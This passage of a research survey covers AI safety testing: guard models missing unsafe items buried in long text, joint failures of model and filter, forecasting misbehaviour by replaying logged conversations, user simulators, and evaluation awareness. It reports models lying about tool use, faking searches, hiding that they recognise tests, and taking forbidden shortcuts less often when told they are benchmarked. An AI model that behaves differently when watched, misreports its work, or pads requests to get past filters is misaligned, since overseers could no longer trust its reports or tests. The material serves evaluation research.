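Guard models have a similar weakness. *LongGuard* introduces SafetyNIAH (NIAH stands for "needle in a haystack"), a test set that places short safe and unsafe items from 17 existing safety datasets inside longer texts. The filler comes from Wikipedia, excluding any passage that at least one of several guard models flagged. The total length ranges from 256 to 32,768 words, the item appears at one of five positions, and the filler is either random or related to the item's subject.

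They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, giving 15 sets of results. Averaged over the 15, the guard models flagged 73% of unsafe items at the shortest length and 23% at the longest. The table shows the rates for six of them.

| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
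| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

As prompts got longer, the share of safe items that the guard models passed fell by only 1.3 points on average, so a developer who watched only for false alarms would notice little change. Part of WildGuard's fall came from outputs that were not readable verdicts. These made up 40% of its outputs at the longest length, and the test counted them as wrong. A service that blocked any prompt without a readable verdict would miss fewer unsafe items but annoy more users.

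The fall in detection could come from the length of the text or from the small share of it that is unsafe. To separate the two effects, the researchers repeated the unsafe item until it filled the whole text. Detection then fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with 51 points when Wikipedia text filled the space. Most of the 51-point fall therefore came from the small unsafe share. In the six guard models they examined more closely, the share of attention on the unsafe item fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

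Detection was generally better when the item was at the start or end of a text than in the middle, which should help when users paste a document and type their request underneath. But at 32,768 words, the advantage of the end position largely disappeared for prompts. Detection was 2 to 4 points better with filler on the same subject than with random filler.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found a small effect in the other direction. It tested five guard models on harmful questions accompanied by harmless Wikipedia documents, and relevant documents tended to change slightly more verdicts than random ones, although this varied by model. Overall, the documents changed 10.9% of the verdicts on questions, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. A single document was enough to cause most of the changes. The two studies aren't directly comparable,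 since this one counted changes in both directions, but both suggest that relevance matters much less than whether other text is present.

Most people don't paste Wikipedia articles into a chatbot, so *LongGuard* also includes a smaller test with other kinds of filler. Average detection by six guard models fell from 68.7% on the shortest texts to 27.3% on the longest when the filler was WildChat conversations, and from 83.7% to 49.0% when it was source code.

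### Checking a long prompt in pieces

A simple fix is to cut a long text into segments, run the guard model on each one and flag the whole text if it flags any segment. For the same six models, this raised the average F1 score on 32,768-word texts from 40.2 to 78.1. F1 combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of flags that are correct. On 256-word texts, segmenting lowered the score slightly.

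The method would probably perform worse in real use. More than half of SafetyNIAH's items are unsafe, whereas nearly all long prompts in ordinary traffic are harmless. A text of 32,768 words contains 128 segments of 256 words. If the guard model wrongly flagged a hypothetical 0.1% of segments and these errors were independent, it would flag about 12% of harmless texts of that length. Splitting can also separate a request like "fix this" from the pasted code that shows whether it is harmful.

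### Failures in the model and the filter together

An unsafe answer reaches the user only if the model complies and the filter misses it. If these failures were independent, a developer could multiply their rates to find how often this happens. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same cases.

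The same surface form can cause both failures. The figures in this table are invented, and for simplicity the failures are independent within each form.

| Form | Share of harmful requests | Model complies | Filter misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and clean | 80% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Under a pasted document | 20% | 11% | 60% | 6.6% |
| All harmful requests | 100% | 3% | 16% | 1.36% |

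A test of clean prompts would predict 50 unsafe answers for every 100,000 harmful requests. Multiplying the overall rates, 3% and 16%, would predict 480. The correct number is 1,360, because the pasted documents that make the model comply more often also make the filter miss more. The difference can be written as a formula:

r_both = m × g + Σ w_f × (m_f − m) × (g_f − g)

Here m is the model's overall rate of unsafe compliance, g is the filter's overall miss rate, m_f and g_f are those rates within form f, and w_f is that form's share of harmful requests. In the example, m × g is 0.48% and the sum is 0.88%. The sum is zero if either rate is the same for every form. It can be negative if, for instance, unrelated documents make a filter miss more harmful requests but make the model decline more often, as they did in one of the retrieval studies.

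Even this formula assumes that, within each form, the filter's misses are independent of the model's answers. If the filter missed every request the model answered, the combined rate would be 3% and the filter would prevent nothing. If it caught all of them, the rate would be zero. The two overall rates are compatible with either case.

Some surface forms found in real prompts seem to affect both a chat model's refusals and the filters or probes that read the prompt. In *Latent Undertow*, heavy typos sometimes turned Llama 3.1 8B's refusals into compliance and also lowered the last-token probe's detection on that model by 6.9 points. Long documents lowered the safety scores of chat models in LongSafety, and long filler lowered detection by guard models in *LongGuard*. These experiments did not measure how often both safeguards failed on the same prompt.

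A guard model built from the chat model it protects may share many of its weaknesses, which could make the two more likely to fail on the same prompts. Llama Guard 3, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. *LongGuard* reports that six guard models and their base models largely rely on the same parts of the network to pick out the unsafe item.

Combining different kinds of filter may help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that averaging the probe's and classifier's scores caught more harmful exchanges than either alone. They tested this on deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards, so it is less clear how well the combination would handle typos or long documents from ordinary users.

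To save money, their production system runs the separate classifier only when the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic. If a request's form gives it a low probe score, the classifier never checks it unless the model's answer raises the score. For such requests, whether the probe's threshold suits their form matters more than the errors of the two filters.

Filters also add to over-refusal, because a harmless request gets an answer only if both the model and the filter let it through. If the model refuses 3% of harmless requests and the filter blocks 1%, together they reject between 3% and 4%, depending on how many requests both reject.

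A tester can measure the combined failure rate by sending the same prompts in each form through the complete system and counting the unsafe answers that reach the user. This takes many prompts when the rate is low. At the hypothetical rate of 0.05% for short, clean requests, 10,000 harmful prompts would produce about five unsafe answers.

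## Test prompts taken from or modelled on real conversations

The experiments described so far mostly start from a standard test prompt and change how it is written. Testers can also start from what users wrote, using replay or generation. In replay, a new model answers messages from logged conversations. In generation, a language model trained on the logs writes new messages in the style of users.

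### Replaying conversations before a release

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then checks the forecast after release. Its researchers call this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in July 2026, sets out five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest. This is the conversation prefix.
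2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade every reply for each tracked kind of misbehaviour, using fixed grader instructions. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

If the sample included the tenant's follow-up question about asthma, the new model would receive the checklist, the question under it, the old model's answer and the follow-up, all unedited. Because the sample is random, nobody has to list the surface forms or estimate their shares of traffic.

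The old model's answer is the least realistic part, because the new model might have answered the first question differently, and the tenant might then have asked something else. The researchers tried simulating several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in early experiments.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about tool use. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates after release. Across 60 pairs of a release and a kind of misbehaviour, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

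The researchers also compared replay with Challenging Prompts, an existing test set of real user prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases. Challenging Prompts did so in 54%, which is close to guessing. The gap is probably due to replay sampling messages in proportion to how often people send them. Realistic spelling and layout cannot explain it, because both methods use messages from real users.

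Replay did less well against a much simpler forecast for GPT-5.4, in which every rate stayed the same as for the previous model. Replay had the smaller error for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was not better on average. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's, so there was little change to predict.

### Errors from old prompts and from the test environment

A replay forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different messages from those in the sample, or because the test environment differs from the real service, for example in how the tools respond. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed two sets of prefixes with GPT-5.4, one from conversations with GPT-5.2 and one from conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Any difference between the two results comes from the prefixes, and any difference between the second result and GPT-5.4's real rate comes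 from the environment.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic in its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that much of the environment error came from generating the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected.

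The 2.5-fold figure is a rough limit on the effect of changes in users' messages from one release to the next. These include changes in topic and earlier replies as well as in spelling or length, so the effect of form alone could be smaller, though opposing effects could also cancel out. The figure does not measure how far off a set like AdvBench would be, because both sets of prefixes came from real users.

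OpenAI also limited the sample to users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' apps, and conversations with file attachments. Excluding attachments matters most for surface form, since attached documents are one of the main sources of long inputs. The sample still includes documents that users pasted as text.

The check after release covers the same filtered traffic, so it cannot reveal an error caused by the missing attachments. For example, if 5% of conversations included an attachment and a kind of misbehaviour were ten times as common in them, the true overall rate would be 1.45 times the rate in the other conversations (0.95 + 0.05 × 10). Neither the forecast nor the check would show the difference.

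For coding agents, most of the prompt consists of tool results, which depend on files and services that may have changed since the original session. To address this, OpenAI had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and records of past tool calls. A judge model was then used to distinguish a real continuation from a simulated one. It misidentified the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time with basic tool simulation and 49.5% when the second model had all this information, where 50% is chance.

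### Replaying WildChat

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could serve as a substitute. They sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations, regenerated the last reply with each of five OpenAI models, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in ChatGPT.

Ninety-five percent of the WildChat predictions fell within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. If WildChat gave a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate would probably lie between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. That range is too wide to show whether a model meets a specific safety target, but the predictions can distinguish common failures from rare ones because the real rates spanned four orders of magnitude. In the July paper, which covers three of the models, the mean error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent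 ChatGPT conversations, so using prompts two to three years out of date increased the average error by only about 40%.

Sheahan and Carroll consider six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting whether work is finished. The raw error was about 37 times as large for these as for the others. WildChat has almost nothing like an agent's long session. About 67% of the sampled conversations contained two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

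The greetings themselves barely distort the estimates. If none of them led to misbehaviour and similar messages never occurred in current traffic, removing them would raise every rate by about 3%, which is small next to a two- or threefold error.

The short chats probably do not explain the whole 37-fold difference either. Some of the six kinds of failure, such as fabricating facts, also occur in ordinary conversation. The six also include calculator hacking, where OpenAI's largest error with its own recent prompts came from the test environment. For GPT-5.1, WildChat produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real rate, so an old chat log can sometimes trigger a failure that involves tools.

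Comparing models may be easier than estimating how often each gives misaligned replies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for writing artificial multi-turn tests of serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring a general quality, such as how well a model handles uncertainty or borderline requests. If they are right, the agreement doesn't show that replay can find the rarer failures that Petri looks for.

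### Rare harms in a random sample

If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.003%, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain three failures on average and have about a 5% chance of containing none. Sheahan and Carroll therefore give 0.003% as the rate at which a failure has a 95% chance of appearing in their sample.

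Measuring how often a failure occurs is harder than observing it once. If a sample is expected to contain three cases, it would contain between one and six about 92% of the time, so the estimated rate could easily be a third of the true rate or double it.

Catching rarer failures takes far more data. The July paper gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 30 million.

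A random sample also contains few harmful requests, so it is hard to measure unsafe compliance separately for each surface form. If one message in 1,000 is a harmful request and the model has the invented failure rates from the first table in this report, a sample of 100,000 messages would include 100 harmful requests and produce about 2.5 unsafe answers: 0.3 to short, clean requests, 1.0 to hurried ones with typos, and 1.2 to those under a pasted document. The sample could give a rough overall failure rate but could not show which form was responsible.

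A tester can instead oversample conversations that seem likely to go wrong and reweight the results, as OpenAI's researchers suggest for future versions. But the sample will be skewed if the selection favours one way of writing. For example, if a moderation classifier picks the conversations and misses harmful requests that come after long documents, the sample will contain too few such requests, and reweighting may not fix that.

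### Models trained to write like users

A language model can also write as many new prompts as a tester needs. Models trained to be helpful assistants imitate users poorly because they write long, polished messages. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants tended to be worse at imitating users. The researchers instead trained a model, UserLM, on the user's side of logged conversations to write the next user message from a short description of the user's aim and the conversation so far.

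The choice of simulated user can change the result of a test. On simulated coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM played the user. Some of this drop may come from UserLM's mistakes, because a simulator that omits a requirement makes the assistant look as if it failed.

Gul, Laban and colleagues tried to fix this with UserLM-2.0 (*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, October 2026). They first trained it on the users' messages in WildChat-4.8M, then had it hold conversations with an assistant. In those conversations, they rewarded it for covering everything in the description, ending the conversation at the right time, and fooling a detector trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones.

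The detector needed regular retraining. When Gul and colleagues kept it fixed, the simulator learned to evade it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. They also tried using a language model to judge naturalness, but the detectors identified the resulting simulators more easily than one trained with no reward for naturalness.

The table compares simulators on 2,000 tasks. A conversation counts as natural if at least one of three detectors rates it as more likely real than simulated. The fourth column gives the average probability that a conversation is real, according to a stricter detector that Gul and colleagues trained separately for each simulator.

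| Who wrote the user's messages | Natural, all tasks | Natural, one-part tasks | Strict detector | Words per part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 34 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 71.8% | 95% | 9.4% | 59 |
| UserLM-2.0 before the reward training | 68.2% | 96% | 25.3% | 54 |
| Original UserLM | 50.2% | 76% | 12.7% | 204 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, told to act as a user | 10.2% | 36% | 0.3% | 83 |
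| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, told to act as a user | 2.1% | 5% | 0.6% | 127 |

Trained simulators do well on the looser measure, but the strict detector could still identify UserLM-2.0 nearly every time. The reward training made it easier for this detector to identify. UserLM-2.0 also used about 1.7 times as many words as real users for each part of a task, so test prompts from it would be too long.

On one-part tasks, UserLM-2.0 included 99% of what the description asked for, compared with 79% on seven-part tasks. This is encouraging for safety tests, since most safety test prompts make a single request. Leaving out a detail can change the intent, though, so a tester would still have to check each generated harmful request against the original.

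Typos and capitals need separate measurements because a detector's score does not show which features distinguished a simulator from real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* found that a model fine-tuned on WildChat matched real users better than role-playing models did on typo rate, length and punctuation, but the result for capitals was inconclusive. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, UserLM's error score was close to that of real users, but UserLM wrote less. If the score counts errors per conversation, UserLM made about 12 errors per 100 words, twice as many as the real users.

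The same study of simulators for building assistants found some evidence that people prefer assistants trained with more realistic simulators. The researchers trained one assistant in conversations with a role-playing model and another in conversations with the fine-tuned simulator. The 283 participants preferred the first assistant to the untrained version 51% of the time, and the second 58% of the time. Giving the role-playing model different personas helped but did not close the gap on a set of real tasks, and using a larger role-playing model did not help.

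### Steering a model away from assistant-like prose

Another approach changes a model's activations while it writes. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model reflect on the same LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations from the user's perspective and from the assistant's. They subtracted the average activation for the assistant's perspective from the average for the user's and called the result the user role vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations made its messages shorter and more casual.

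A model judge scored messages from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually the writer gave out information. The mean was 1.51 without the vector and 3.76 with the vector at its strongest setting in the most responsive layer. In an example about help with flat-pack furniture, the model without the vector listed the manual, the parts, the tools and the need to assemble it securely. With the vector, it wrote a greeting and two short sentences.

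Both messages had correct spelling and punctuation. None of the three scores measures typos or missing capitals, so the method has not been shown to reproduce them.

Too much steering also exaggerates the simulated user's traits. Jeong and colleagues capped the steering strength because stronger steering degraded the output. In tutoring conversations, steering exaggerated the instructed behaviour by an average of 17.9 percentage points relative to real users. A test set made this way could contain a higher proportion of curt messages than real traffic, and a model that handles curt messages badly would then appear less safe than it is.

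A simulator can also match people's style without matching their choices, which matters in tests longer than one message. *TRACER* describes a customer-service simulator that human judges could barely tell from real customers. On the same task, general-purpose models playing customers agreed to leave their contact details between 5.8% and 79.7% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 51.2% for real customers.

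### Signs that a prompt is a test

Surface form could also reveal that a prompt is a test. If a model detects that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently from how it would with a real user. A set of neat, similar prompts might then measure only how the model behaves in tests.

OpenAI's replay study measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and guessed whether it came from a test. Two monitors searched the model's reasoning, one for statements that the model was in an alignment test (a test for behaviour such as deception or cheating) and the other for reasoning about how the model was being overseen.

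| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons that it is in an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

Replayed conversations had rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations on all three measures. The detector therefore labelled at most about 14% of the replayed conversations as tests.

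Newer models suspect alignment tests much more often. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is not directly comparable with the 1.20% to 26.80% for GPT-5.2, because the tests and the measure were different.

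A model can also recognise that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model identified evaluations correctly 80% of the time but disclosed that it was aware of being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations correctly less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%).

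### Form or scenario as the cue

These rates do not show that surface form makes tests detectable, because the traditional tests also differed from real conversations in their subjects, their tools and the situations they put the model in. The detector's reasoning was mainly about format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms were mostly real conversations in which people tried out the model or asked for help with school assignments, and these resemble tests in content as well as form.

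Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used four sets of prompts to separate format from purpose. Two came from tests, one of standard benchmark questions and one of opening lines from the dialogue test MuTual. The other two came from ShareGPT, one of users' original messages and one of similar messages rewritten as benchmark questions, such as multiple choice. To tell tests from ordinary use, she used probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. She trained the usual kind of probe only on benchmark questions and original ShareGPT messages, matched in length, and a second kind on all four sets.

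| Prompts | Usual probe labels as test | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark question. It labelled real users' requests as tests once they had that layout, and missed test prompts that lacked it. Rewriting the ShareGPT messages in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect.

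The second probe is weaker evidence that the model represents a prompt's purpose. All of its examples of ordinary use came from ShareGPT and none of its test examples did, so the probe might have learned to recognise the source. Fomin showed that probes can do this easily.

Both probes labelled every AdvBench and HarmBench prompt as ordinary use. That fits the result for formal tone, because these prompts are mostly clean sentences without a template. But neither probe was trained on safety prompts, so neither could have learned what makes an AdvBench request recognisable. A newer model might recognise one from its wording, or because the whole set was in its training data.

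*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of evaluation awareness barely correlated in the open models it tested. A change in a prompt's form that changes a probe's reading might therefore not affect what a model writes about being tested, or whether it refuses.

These studies support the claim that real conversations look less like tests to a model than traditional tests do, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from typos, length or the lack of a template. None of them changed only the form of real and artificial prompts. A tester could correct the spelling and layout of logged harmful requests, rewrite AdvBench requests as hurried messages, and measure test awareness and refusals on every version.

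### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models used as agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved safely less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the success rate substantially, with the correct objective and an incorrect one moving it in opposite directions.

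The models that did worst in tests relative to real use were those that most often guessed the wrong objective. An artificial prompt may therefore distort results more by misleading a model about what the tester wants than by revealing the test. This could make the model look less safe than it is, whereas the usual worry is that a model behaves well only when it is being watched.

In an informal experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models a coding task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Some runs began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one scenario.

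This result need not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line included what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a benchmark. Fable 5.2 is also newer than the models in most studies of evaluation awareness. For such a model, any hint in a prompt that its behaviour is being tested could lower its measured failure rate. The form of the prompt could be such a hint if the model has learned to associate that form with tests.

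### Privacy, old logs and mixed test sets

Replay works best with recent private conversations, so the company whose model is being tested has the best data for the test. OpenAI removed identifying information before using its conversations and published only totals. Outsiders can repeat the method on WildChat but cannot inspect the original prompts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods, alongside fixed test sets and adversarial audits.

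Simulators reduce the need to share logs, but they do not remove the privacy problem. Gul and colleagues warn that a model trained on private conversations may reproduce personal information from them. UserLM-2.0 reduced this risk by training on a public log, WildChat, so it learned how WildChat's users write. Its training conversations also included no tools or files.

UserLM-2.0 was also trained only on the part of WildChat that the dataset's filters classed as non-toxic. People who send harmful requests may write differently from other users, and the training data included few examples of their writing. The model can probably write realistic harmless questions for an over-refusal test, but nobody has shown that its harmful requests would resemble real ones. Gul and colleagues also removed conversations with only one user message, although a typical safety test has only one.

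Logs also go out of date while a model is still in use. OpenAI found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. Its researchers concluded that they should probably have used only the latest conversations.

Most of the work of replay is in the initial setup. According to OpenAI, traditional tests need more manual work because each one requires its own prompts and setup, whereas replay reuses conversations and graders once the system exists. Generating conversations is also cheap once the simulator is trained. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 usable conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205.20 with GPT-5.6-Sol. Most of the difference comes from the price of each conversation, since UserLM-2.0 is a small model, but it also produces usable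 conversations about seven times as often (46.2% against 6.7%).

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a test set that combines several sources. Some prompts come from places where people ask real questions, with minimal editing. Experts write others for situations that real questions rarely cover, and synthetic prompts fill the remaining gaps or provide matched versions for comparison. About 65% of the set stays the same between rounds of testing so that testers can compare results over time, and the rest changes as the subject does. The prompts remain private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

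Such a set contains more difficult cases than users would send, so an estimate for real use has to come from the real prompts alone or from a weighted average.
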